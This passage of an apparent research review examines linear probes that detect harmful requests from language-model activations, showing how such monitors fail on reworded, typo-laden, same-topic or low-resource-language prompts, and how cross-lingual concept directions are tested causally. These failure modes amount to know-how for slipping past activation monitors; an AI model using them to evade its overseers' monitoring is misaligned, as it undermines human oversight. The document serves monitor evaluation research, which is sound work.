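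In some models, the direction differs by source. David and Fomin computed a mean difference for each source of attacks. In Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine between these directions was only 0.18, and a direction computed from all but one source had an AUROC of 0.74 on the omitted source. The same test gave an AUROC of 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3.5-9B, so the sources largely share a direction in those models.

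### An AUROC far below one half

*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, removes the words that best predict the label. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several models, which the paper interprets as heavy reliance on surface cues.

The fall to an AUROC of 0.10 needs explaining, because guessing would give 0.5. The probe still separates the two classes well but ranks them in the wrong order, so reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.90. Researchers who report only the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, as Llorente-Saguer does, would not see this reversal.

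Removing the cue words can make harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones if those words had been outweighing another cue that lowers harmful prompts' scores. Suppose the cue words add 3 to a harmful prompt's score, while the rest of its wording puts it 1 below the average harmless prompt. Harmful prompts then average 2 higher than harmless ones, and if the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, AUROC is 0.998. Removing the cue words leaves the harmful prompts averaging 1 lower than the harmless ones, and AUROC falls to 0.08.

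A score under 0.10 is more informative than a fall to 0.5 would have been. Removing "bomb" from a request to build one may also remove the harm, and a probe that tracked intent perfectly should then score about 0.5. It should not rank what is left of the harmful prompts below the harmless ones. The lower score therefore indicates that the remaining text differs systematically between the classes in some way other than harm, and that the probe responds to this difference.

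### Harmless prompts that look harmful

In the opposite manipulation, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while preserving its grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove their characteristic phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned patterns of instruction.

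The first result is strong evidence that form matters to these probes. The recovery is weaker evidence, because all the paraphrases are harmless. A probe that classified every unfamiliar prompt as harmless would also get them right, and the misses on AdvBench and HarmBench suggest that probes of this kind tend to do this. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts in the same way would distinguish the two explanations. Training also didn't penalize the probes for relying on form, since every prompt with AdvBench's phrasing was harmful. The activations may therefore contain a better direction that the probes didn't learn.

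Wang and colleagues also tested whether the probes respond to vocabulary, using the safe prompts from XSTest, such as the question about killing a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe prompts of eight types, written as contrasts to the safe ones. Tsatsos merged each safe type with its unsafe contrast, which gave eight groups, and held out one group at a time. Without the merging, a probe could train on "kill a person" and be tested on "kill a Python process".

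Tsatsos also chose the layer without using the test group, fitting a mean difference at every layer on six of the seven training groups and scoring it on the seventh. After each training group had been scored this way, the layer with the best average was chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which group was the test group.

The probes' average AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The probes beat that classifier on every held-out group in every model, so they had learned something about unsafe requests that carried over to new alarming words and that the classifier could not learn from the same prompts.

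Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from another source. Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes to OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse too readily. The set included 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation classified as safe. The AUROCs below measure how well the probes separate these two groups. Tsatsos also ran the probes on 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions, but only to measure how often the probes flag requests that involve no sensitive topic.

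| | XSTest, held-out groups | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, four models | 0.878 to 0.931 | 0.669 to 0.840 |
| Best text-only AUROC | 0.728 | 0.640 |
| Probe's lead | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.20 |

At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions. But they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, which suggests that they partly track how harmful a prompt sounds. Some of these false alarms could be labeling errors, since Tsatsos took the labels from OR-Bench's moderation without checking them independently.

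The threshold also transferred poorly. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. This drop may overstate the effect of changing datasets. A probe with thousands of weights can fit 450 training prompts almost perfectly and give them extreme scores, so a threshold based on those scores would be too strict for any new prompts. But an overly strict threshold can't explain the lower AUROC.

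### Pairs on the same topic

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) measured ranking and threshold performance separately. Schwarz computed mean-difference directions in five models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, using max pooling and removing final punctuation. Schwarz then set the threshold so that about 95% of a second sample of AdvBench prompts exceeded it. On unseen AdvBench prompts and safe XSTest prompts, AUROC was at least 0.996, and few of the safe prompts exceeded the threshold.

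Even probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca therefore need not have the high false-alarm rate that Wang and colleagues found on XSTest. Wang and colleagues read the last token at the last layer, while Schwarz pooled all tokens and selected a layer. Either the pooling or the choice of layer might explain the different results. Schwarz's comparison is also easy, because AdvBench and XSTest differ in topic and style as well as in harm.

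Schwarz then tested the same directions on 70 pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form. One request in each pair asked for something harmful, like deploying malware, and the other asked for legitimate work, like analysing malware after an attack. AUROC fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. The old thresholds still caught at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones, including 69 of the 70 in Llama-3.1-8B.

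This threshold flagged too much, while Wang and colleagues' flagged too little. Choosing a new threshold on some of the pairs and applying it to the others reduced the problem, but the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Yet within a pair, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner 83% to 93% of the time. Two pairs of made-up scores show how this can happen:

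| Topic | Harmful request | Legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 5 | 4 |
| Fraud | 3 | 2 |

In each pair, the harmful request scores higher than the legitimate one. But the legitimate malware request scores higher than the harmful fraud request, so AUROC is only 0.75 and no single threshold classifies all four correctly. The scores depend more on topic than on what the person wants to do. Schwarz's results fit this pattern, in that the directions respond to both topic and intent, and differences between topics obscure the differences within them.

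The training data seem largely responsible. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, they could detect the distinction in all three models tested. *The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar improvement from training on contrasting prompts with shared vocabulary, though only in a small pilot study. The activations evidently contain information about the requested action that a direction computed from AdvBench and Alpaca mostly fails to isolate.

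### Several directions and strict false-alarm limits

Llorente-Saguer's results are the strongest evidence for probes trained on broad data. In 12 small models, directions fitted to 100 prompts per class from AdvBench and Alpaca also worked on harmful prompts from two other benchmarks and on XSTest's safe prompts. The average AUROC was 0.975 for a mean difference and 0.982 for a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. But the harmless prompts weren't matched to the harmful ones by topic, so the test couldn't reveal the overlap that Schwarz found.

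A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful prompts when used as a monitor. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a monitor that reads every message can use only those that produce very few false alarms. With the false-alarm rate held at 1%, the mean difference caught 71% of harmful prompts and the optimised direction caught 80%, although their AUROCs differed by only 0.007. A separate safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%.

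There is also no single "harm direction" to call lexical or abstract. In four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the maximum over the prompt's tokens and another from the last token of the formatted prompt, at the same layer. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, but each still ranked prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.91 when applied to the other's vectors.

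The shape of the depth profile also depended on the scoring method. In three versions of Qwen2.5, scores based on the dot product of a prompt's vector with a direction fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20. Scores based on the angle between the prompt's vector and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95 throughout. A researcher using dot products would report that the models lose the signal and then recover it, while one using angles would report a flat profile.

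### Three typos

Typing errors rarely change what a person wants, so a probe for intent should be robust to them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on prompts from 29 datasets, using the last token of the user's message at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then added an average of 3.3 character errors to each test prompt, such as a mistyped last word or a full stop in place of a question mark.

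AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of malicious prompts the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

The loss depends more on where the typos occur than on vocabulary. A typo rotated the vector at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, and the effect fell to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Typos near the end of a message therefore disturb the one vector the probe uses. Probes that combined information from all tokens lost at most half a percentage point.

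In a harsher test, every second word had a typo. The last-token probe lost 6.9 points, less than it had lost from a few errors near the end. A probe that responded only to exact spellings should have lost far more. But the model may repair misspelled words as it processes them, so the probe could still be tracking words regardless of how they are spelled.

Changing the dataset hurt the probes' performance more than either kind of typo did. When David and colleagues left whole datasets out of training, AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 for the five probe designs they tried, even on clean text.

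### Asking the model to classify

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models had little trouble with the prompts that the probes had failed on. Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.8% of AdvBench and 99.5% of HarmBench as harmful, and accepted every Alpaca and Dolly prompt as harmless. The last-layer probe on the same model had flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench. A probe's reliance on vocabulary or phrasing therefore doesn't show that the model can do no better.

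It is less clear how much better, because these four sets are easy to tell apart by their words. Asking the models about the prompts that GPT-4o had made harmless, or about XSTest's safe questions, would be a stronger test of whether they judge intent. The question also changes the activations. A model may be able to tell whether a request is harmful when asked, but may not represent this in a form that a linear probe can read when given only the request.

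David and Fomin combined the two approaches. After the user's message, they added a short instruction asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and they trained the probe on the last token of that instruction. Compared with no added text, average AUROC on unseen datasets rose by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Llama's AUROC on HarmBench rose from 80.9 to 91.1.

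The class names hardly affected the ranking. An instruction to sort inputs into "A" and "B", with neither label explained, raised AUROC by 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. An irrelevant fact about the ocean made no difference in Llama but raised AUROC by 1.3 points in Gemma. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, however, the names had a large effect in Llama: the meaningful labels raised the share of malicious prompts the probe caught by 19.6 percentage points, while "A" and "B" lowered it by 8.4 points.

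David and Fomin don't claim that their probes read harmfulness itself. An instruction to classify might make many properties of the input easier to read, or it might draw on a sensitivity to harm that the models acquired in safety training. To find out which, they propose using the same instruction with a probe for something unrelated to safety, such as the type of task.

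## Does the direction survive translation?

A paraphrase usually keeps some of a text's most informative words, and a probe can often respond to the replacements in the same way because similar words have similar embeddings. Translation replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning. A request for help poisoning someone shares almost no tokens with its Mandarin version, so scores learned for particular English words would not help a probe classify the Mandarin. If a direction fitted on English still ranks harmful Mandarin requests above harmless ones, it must track something that the model represents similarly in both languages.

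A direction that survives translation can still represent something quite simple. A model that gave "terrible" and the German "schrecklich" similar vectors could pass the test with a feature for single words. Passing shows that the direction doesn't depend on particular tokens, but the model may not have combined any words to produce it.

### Fitting in one language, scoring in another

The test follows the same steps as the layer-by-layer rewording test, with two languages in place of two wordings. AUROC is again safer than accuracy, since a change of language can shift every text along the direction. At each layer, researchers also fit a second direction on texts in the new language and score it on the same set-aside texts, which shows how well any direction could be expected to do there. An AUROC of 0.70 in Mandarin is poor if a probe trained on Mandarin gets 0.95, but nearly as good as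 possible if that probe gets 0.72. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) takes this precaution by checking that probes for grammatical sentences work within German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin before applying English-trained probes to those languages.

Studies that compare whole vectors need a further control, because a model's vectors for any two sentences are similar to some degree. Researchers therefore compare a sentence's vector with those of its translation and of a different sentence's translation. Only the difference between the two similarities can reflect the sentence's content.

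### A book in place of a lemon

Most early evidence for shared concepts came from watching a model translate. Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a vector from an earlier layer to see which tokens that vector favours. On simple tasks in other languages, Llama 2's middle layers favoured the English word, and later layers favoured the word in the target language. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader "semantic hub hypothesis", that models map different languages and other kinds of data into one shared space organised around the language that dominates their training.

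Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether models use such shared concepts to produce their answers. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five examples of word translation, followed by a word to translate. In one illustration, the first prompt asks for "book" to go from German to Italian and the second for "lemon" to go from French to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt at a single layer, a method known as activation patching, and let the model continue. Over 200 pairs of prompts, the answer depended on the layer:

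| Layer of the copied vector | Most likely answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to about 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| About 16 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

From about layer 12, the last token's vector determines the language of the answer, and from about layer 16 it also determines the concept. Between those layers, copying the vector changes the answer's language but not its concept.

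Two explanations fit this pattern. The model might represent concept and language separately, so that the vector for a concept *C* in language ℓ is the sum *z*_C + *z*_ℓ. Or it might have a different vector for "book" in each language and a separate mechanism for translating between each pair of languages.

To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. They took the vectors for "book" from five prompts, whose input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average. If concept and language are separate, the average is

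$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept part in full. If the five language parts are equally long and unrelated, their average is only 1/√5, or about 45%, as long as each one. If the model instead had a separate vector for each language, the average would be a mixture unlike the input that any of its translation mechanisms normally receives.

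The model was more likely to produce the right Chinese word with the averaged vector than with the vector from a single language. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same pair of languages gave no improvement, so the gain came from varying the languages. Dumas and colleagues compare averaging across languages to a majority vote, in which errors specific to one language cancel. They found the same improvement in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. The averaged vectors also let models write definitions about as good as those they wrote when given the word itself.

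The translation result is slightly weakened because Chinese was both the target language and one of the five input languages, so the average contained a contribution from the correct answer. The definition test in French gave similar results without this problem, since its sources were English, Korean, Japanese, Estonian and Finnish. Dumas and colleagues also excluded pairs of concepts whose words shared tokens, which keeps the possible answers distinguishable, but related languages such as German and Dutch may still write the same concept with similar tokens.

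The averaging experiment gives little evidence about the depth at which the shared concept forms, even though patching worked equally well from any starting layer between 0 and 15. Each patch replaced the vector at the starting layer and at all later ones, so a patch that began at layer 0 also supplied the finished representation from layer 15. The concepts were also simple, mostly things one can draw. The results support a shared representation of "book", but they can't show whether a model also has one for "not wonderful" or for a harmful intention.

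### Where translations converge

In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) compared English sentences with Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean ones in three 32-layer models. They measured how much more similar a sentence's last-token vector was to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence. The difference was small in the first and last layers and largest in the middle.

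They found a similar peak with a measure based on neighbours. For each English sentence, they took the five nearest English sentences and the five sentences nearest to its translation in the other language, then counted how many neighbours matched. This measure compares how sentences are arranged within each language, so it can be high even if one arrangement is rotated relative to the other. A high value therefore doesn't guarantee that a direction fitted on English will work in Japanese.

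Tezuka and Inoue also trained logistic classifiers to distinguish translations from unrelated pairs, using the two sentences' vectors joined end to end. At most layers, accuracy was about 70% or more. But such a classifier only adds a score for one sentence to a score for the other. Like a probe that adds word scores for "not" and "wonderful", it can't account for how its two inputs relate, so its accuracy probably reflects some other difference between the two sets of sentences.

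An intervention gave stronger evidence. The researchers identified 1,000 neurons that moved vectors towards the shared region and switched them off. This sharply reduced the advantage of translations over unrelated pairs. It also lowered scores on questions that Llama 3 8B had previously answered well, by 0.41 in Dutch and 0.49 in Italian on a scale from 0 to 1, while switching off random neurons lowered them by at most 0.04. The loss was only 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean. This is puzzling because, if the neurons mainly bring distant languages closer to English, the losses should be larger in Japanese and Korean than in Dutch and Italian, which lie close to English from the start.

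Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared English with Mandarin, which removes most of the help from a common alphabet. At each layer, they grouped token vectors from both languages into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. They then recorded how each sentence's tokens were spread over the clusters. If *p*_c and *q*_c are the shares of an English sentence and a Mandarin sentence in cluster *c*, their overlap is

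$$\sum_c \min(p_c, q_c)$$

Most of this overlap was unrelated to translation. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.244 across layers for translated pairs and 0.201 for shuffled pairs. The table gives the excess over shuffled pairs.

| Model | Layers | Average excess | Largest excess | Layer of the largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 2 |
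| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0.049 | 0.119 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0.043 | 0.101 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 10 |

GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, shows almost no effect, so the effect depends on training. The Qwen3 peaks come between 16% and 22% of the way through the models, and the Llama peak comes almost at the start. These peaks are much earlier than the middle layers where Tezuka and Inoue found the closest match in a similar Llama model.

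The unit of comparison may explain the difference. Specht and colleagues compared clusters of tokens, so a match could come from a pair of translated words or from punctuation. A question usually remains a question in translation, so shuffling removes that match as well as the match in meaning. They mention punctuation and sentence structure as possible explanations for part of the excess. Tezuka and Inoue used the vector at the last token, which can match only after attention has gathered the content of the sentence. An early peak for token clusters is therefore compatible with a later peak for sentences.

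### Are early layers language-agnostic?

An early concept direction would be much easier to accept as abstract if the earliest layers represented meaning in a form common to all languages. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making models answer in a chosen language, infers that early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct encode language-agnostic features and later ones encode what the model needs to write in a particular language. It computed a vector for each of 32 languages at every layer. The vectors were most alike in the early layers and least alike in layers 22 to 32. Linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, and most neurons specific to one language were in layers 24 to 28.

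However, languages can also be hard to separate at a layer that has no shared meaning. At layer 0, "dog" and the Spanish "perro" each have a fixed vector, which need not indicate the word's language or be close to the other vector. On this token-bound view, an early layer represents thousands of separate tokens, and a linear probe struggles because the tokens of one language have no single direction in common. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports this view, as it found that the language-specific features in early layers often respond to single tokens rather than to a language as a whole.

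Accuracy also depends on whether a classifier is given single tokens or whole sentences. *CLaS-Bench* fits at least one of its classifiers to activations at single tokens, and some tokens, such as commas, digits and short word fragments, occur in many languages. Suppose a fifth of the tokens are equally common in two languages and the rest occur in only one. A classifier at layer 0 can then get at most 90% of single tokens right, because it has to guess on the shared ones. But a sentence of 20 tokens almost certainly contains some that occur in only one of the languages. In later layers, attention has brought information from those tokens to the shared ones, so accuracy on single tokens rises even though the sentence's language was already identifiable at layer 0.

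Results for whole sentences fit this explanation. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) averaged the token vectors of parallel Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences from the European Parliament, using Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. The three languages overlapped slightly more at layer 8 but were still easy to tell apart.

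*CLaS-Bench* itself contains evidence against the claim. Adding the difference between two languages' average activations changed the language of the answer even in early layers, where a low strength was enough for a score above 80%. Activation vectors are usually shorter in early layers, so the same strength is a larger relative change there. Still, the difference vector must contain something specific to the language to have had this effect.

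The token-bound view therefore explains the first layers better. But under either view, it remains open whether a concept direction is shared across languages. A model can represent languages far apart from each other and still represent approval along the same direction in all of them. Similarly, Bernardi and colleagues found that each condition can have its own offset without changing an abstract variable's direction. The only way to tell whether the concept direction is shared is to score that direction itself in another language.

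### Concept directions from stories in five languages

The largest test of this kind covers 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, had two language models write stories for both sides of each pair, in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. Each direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sides. The researchers computed the direction from four languages and used it to classify stories in the fifth.

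The median AUROC was 0.997 in Qwen3-8B and 0.999 in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. With equal amounts of training data, a direction from the other four languages did as well as one from the omitted language. The two directions were also similar, with a median cosine of about 0.95. Changing the model that wrote the stories altered the direction more (cosine of about 0.87), but AUROC stayed at 0.993 or higher.

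The stories control for topic better than most datasets do. For each pair, genre and language, the writing model wrote one setup and then both stories from it, so that, for example, an honest character and a deceptive one faced the same situation. The stories also seldom named the side of the pair they portrayed, and for the median pair none did.

Simple word statistics from the stories still predicted how reproducible a direction would be (rank correlation 0.58 to 0.67). When the two sides used similar words, as with truthfulness and lying, it took more stories to get a stable direction. So differences in wording make a direction easier to find, and the averages over tokens probably include some of those differences. If the embedding table places translated words close together, a layer-0 direction might also transfer to a new language. Scherbakov and colleagues report the transfer test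 at only one layer per model, between layers 14 and 22, so the test can't show whether the layers created the common direction or it was already present in the embeddings.

The test is also easier than transfer from one language to another. Each direction was trained on four languages, which helps average out what is peculiar to each, and all five languages are common in the training data of language models.

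### What else survives translation

Names and numerals often stay the same in translation. In a Spanish version of the statement that Chicago is in Japan, "Chicago" is unchanged and "Japan" becomes "Japón", so a probe that had learned something about those names could still use it. Related languages also share much of their ordinary vocabulary. Martins and Dunn cite an estimate that up to 85% of Spanish and Portuguese words are cognates, words with a common origin and often a similar form. One of their test sentences, "Este documento será publicado esta semana", is correct in both languages, so translating it between them changes no tokens.

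Even unrelated words may have something in common if they use the same alphabet. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) tests whether the units that other studies linked to particular languages follow the language or surface cues such as script, and its title suggests that script matters more. Pairs with different scripts, such as English and Mandarin, are therefore more informative than English and Spanish. To measure how much shared spelling contributes, researchers can also train a text-only classifier on one language and test it on the other. For example, a classifier that counts runs of characters in English would recognise "terrible" in Spanish because the spelling is the same.

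Translation also preserves topic, as paraphrase does, so a probe that tracks death instead of grief will transfer well. Grammatical form often stays the same too, so a probe that classifies questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would make the same mistake in German.

A model might also translate its input internally. Suppose it turns "schrecklich" into something close to "terrible" by layer 10. A probe trained on English that scores single words would fail on German at layer 0 and succeed from layer 10 onwards. The rising curve would look like a concept emerging, but the model would only have translated a word. To rule this out, researchers could translate the contrasts that word scores can't solve, such as "wonderful" and "not wonderful", and test an English-trained probe on the translations.

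How far models work through English is uncertain. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) repeated Wendler's type of test on several models. In Llama 2, English words often stayed likely even in translation between two other languages. The effect was weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus, two models with better multilingual abilities. On open-ended questions, the logit lens made the middle and later layers look much more English than did a method that compared the same vectors with typical vectors for each language. The logit lens describes a vector only in terms of output tokens, and a vector may make an English word likely without lying in the region that English text occupies.

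*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) also points to a special role for English. In Llama-3.2-1B, grammar probes trained on English transferred better than those trained on other languages. The paper describes this as consistent with an English-dominated space, but the English probes may simply have been better.

### When transfer fails

A direction may work in English and fail in Hindi because it depends on English words, because the model represents the property badly in Hindi, or because the model represents it well in Hindi but along a different direction.

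Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, shows how easily these explanations are confused. Rahbar trained probes in 17 languages to tell whether a verb agrees with its subject, using the middle layer of the multilingual model XGLM-1.7B. The probes did worse on other languages the more those languages differed in syntax from the training language, with a correlation of −0.66 over 272 ordered pairs. This looks like evidence that distant languages share less structure.

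The probes for four languages, however, failed even on their own language. Accuracy was 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic, where guessing gives 50%. All four are among the five languages that differ most from the rest. Without them, the correlation weakened to −0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.18. Part of that change may have come from the narrower range of distances left after removing them. Rahbar doesn't claim to know how much of the original trend was due to bad probes, because the design can't separate the two causes.

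Rahbar then added each language's direction to the model's activations while it read sentences in the other languages. Compared with random directions of the same size, this strengthened the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by an average of 2.85 on a natural-log scale, which multiplies the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities by about 17. The average effect was positive for all 17 source languages, including the four whose probes had failed. A direction can therefore score poorly on the transfer test and still have a useful effect in other languages. Rahbar found no reliable sign that this effect weakened with distance (p = 0.155).

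A property can also have the same internal structure in two languages but different coordinates. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tests an extreme case by moving activations for a fact from a model trained only on English into a model trained only on another language. The activations sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect when inserted directly. After a rotation fitted on other text, they moved the prediction towards the intended answer in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random vectors. An English direction would fail a direct transfer test here, even though the two models arrange the relevant information in much the same way. The mismatch should be smaller within a single multilingual model, but a partial rotation between languages would still lower the score.

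These possibilities make it difficult to interpret weak transfer in safety research. Earlier studies had suggested that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests is much the same across languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, for which models have far less training data. They computed a mean difference *r* between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

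$$\frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}} = \cos(r_{\text{en}}, r)\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert r_{\text{en}}\rVert}$$

At layer 16, literal translations retained less than 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. A low figure can come from a different direction or a shorter vector. Both contributed for Swahili in Llama, where the cosine was 0.46 and the vector was about 59% as long as the English one. In the other 11 cases, the cosine was between −0.15 and 0.14, so the directions had little in common with the English one.

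Oppong and colleagues also rewrote the harmful prompts to suit local culture. Within each language, the directions from the literal and rewritten prompts had cosines of at least 0.95, which they take as evidence that the model understands both versions alike. But they computed both directions by subtracting the same set of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that set, such as its style or topics, appears in both directions and makes them more similar.

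Because the transfer is weak, a monitor built on the English direction would probably miss many harmful requests in these languages. The probes in the study learned only from English, so a low score in Twi could mean that the English direction tracks English words, but it could also mean that the model understands Twi poorly. Training and testing a probe within Twi, on harmful and harmless requests about the same topics, would help to tell these explanations apart.

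## Does the model use the direction, and at what depth?

Some of Rahbar's grammar directions influenced the model even though they scored badly as probes. A probe can also read a property perfectly from activations when that property has no effect on what the model writes. Rewording and translation test what a direction tracks, but researchers have to change the activations and watch the output to find out whether the model uses it.

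A model can easily carry a word-based signal without using it. If the embedding marks approving words along a direction *v*, this can affect the output only if the weights respond to *v* in a later layer or in the final step, which turns the last vector into a score for each possible next token. Otherwise, a probe may detect the signal at every layer, but removing it won't change the output.

The features that make up a probe's direction may only partly match those the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into sparse-autoencoder features, then ranked them by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's behaviour depended on them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only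 on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features.

### Removing, adding and patching

To remove a direction *v* of length 1, researchers subtract each vector's component along it and let the remaining layers run on the result:

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Every text then has the value 0 along *v*. If texts normally average +3 there, 0 is itself an unusual input for the later layers, so *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) moves every text to the average instead. With μ for the average vector, the formula becomes

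$$h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Adding a direction, or steering, uses a chosen strength α:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Any large enough push disrupts a model, so *Steering the Language Axis* compares the result with random directions scaled to the same length.

Patching takes the new value from another prompt. To copy only the component along *v* from prompt A into prompt B, researchers compute

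$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Many copy the whole vector instead, as Dumas and colleagues did with translation prompts, but that transfers words and meaning together. A common measure of success is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes, where *s* is the model's score for A's answer:

$$r = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_B}{s_A - s_B}$$

If the score is 10 in A, 2 in B and 8 after patching, the patch recovers 75% of the gap.

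### What each kind of feature predicts

Adding a direction for approving words while a model is writing should make those words more likely, so that "wonderful" appears whatever the text is about. Adding a direction for approval should make the model's verdict more favourable, however the model expresses it. The model might give a film four stars, recommend it to a friend or praise it in German.

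When the model is rating a text that someone else wrote, Leung's negated adjectives allow sharper predictions:

| Intervention | If *v* tracks approving words | If *v* tracks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Remove *v* | Ratings get worse for reviews with words of praise but not for scenes that imply approval | Ratings get worse for both |
| Add *v* at "terrible" in "not terrible" | The phrase works like "not wonderful", so the rating falls, or stays the same if the model has already combined the words | The rating rises |
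| Copy the value along *v* from "not terrible" into "terrible" | No change, because the adjective is the same | The rating rises |

Many outcomes would fit both columns. If steering makes "wonderful" more likely in a film review, *v* may still be abstract, because approving reviews contain approving words. If removing *v* worsens the model's ratings of ordinary reviews, the model may have been using the words or a judgement based on them. Even if steering changes the model's verdict across different wordings, the result is ambiguous when the researcher steers at an early layer. Adding a word signal there is much like inserting the word into the prompt, and later layers will compute the usual judgement from it.

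### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the removal test on BERT. Using iterative nullspace projection, they trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no classifier did better than always choosing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output step, to see whether the drop in performance came from the missing property.

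The table shows the results at BERT's last layer when the words were visible in the input. Before any removal, the model got 94% of the words right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
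| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries much more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the model may have used it at an earlier layer.

Removing information can have different effects across layers even when a probe's depth profile is fairly flat. Probes could read part of speech with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11, where word-prediction accuracy fell by 41 points. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removal mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read part of speech accurately only towards the final layers.

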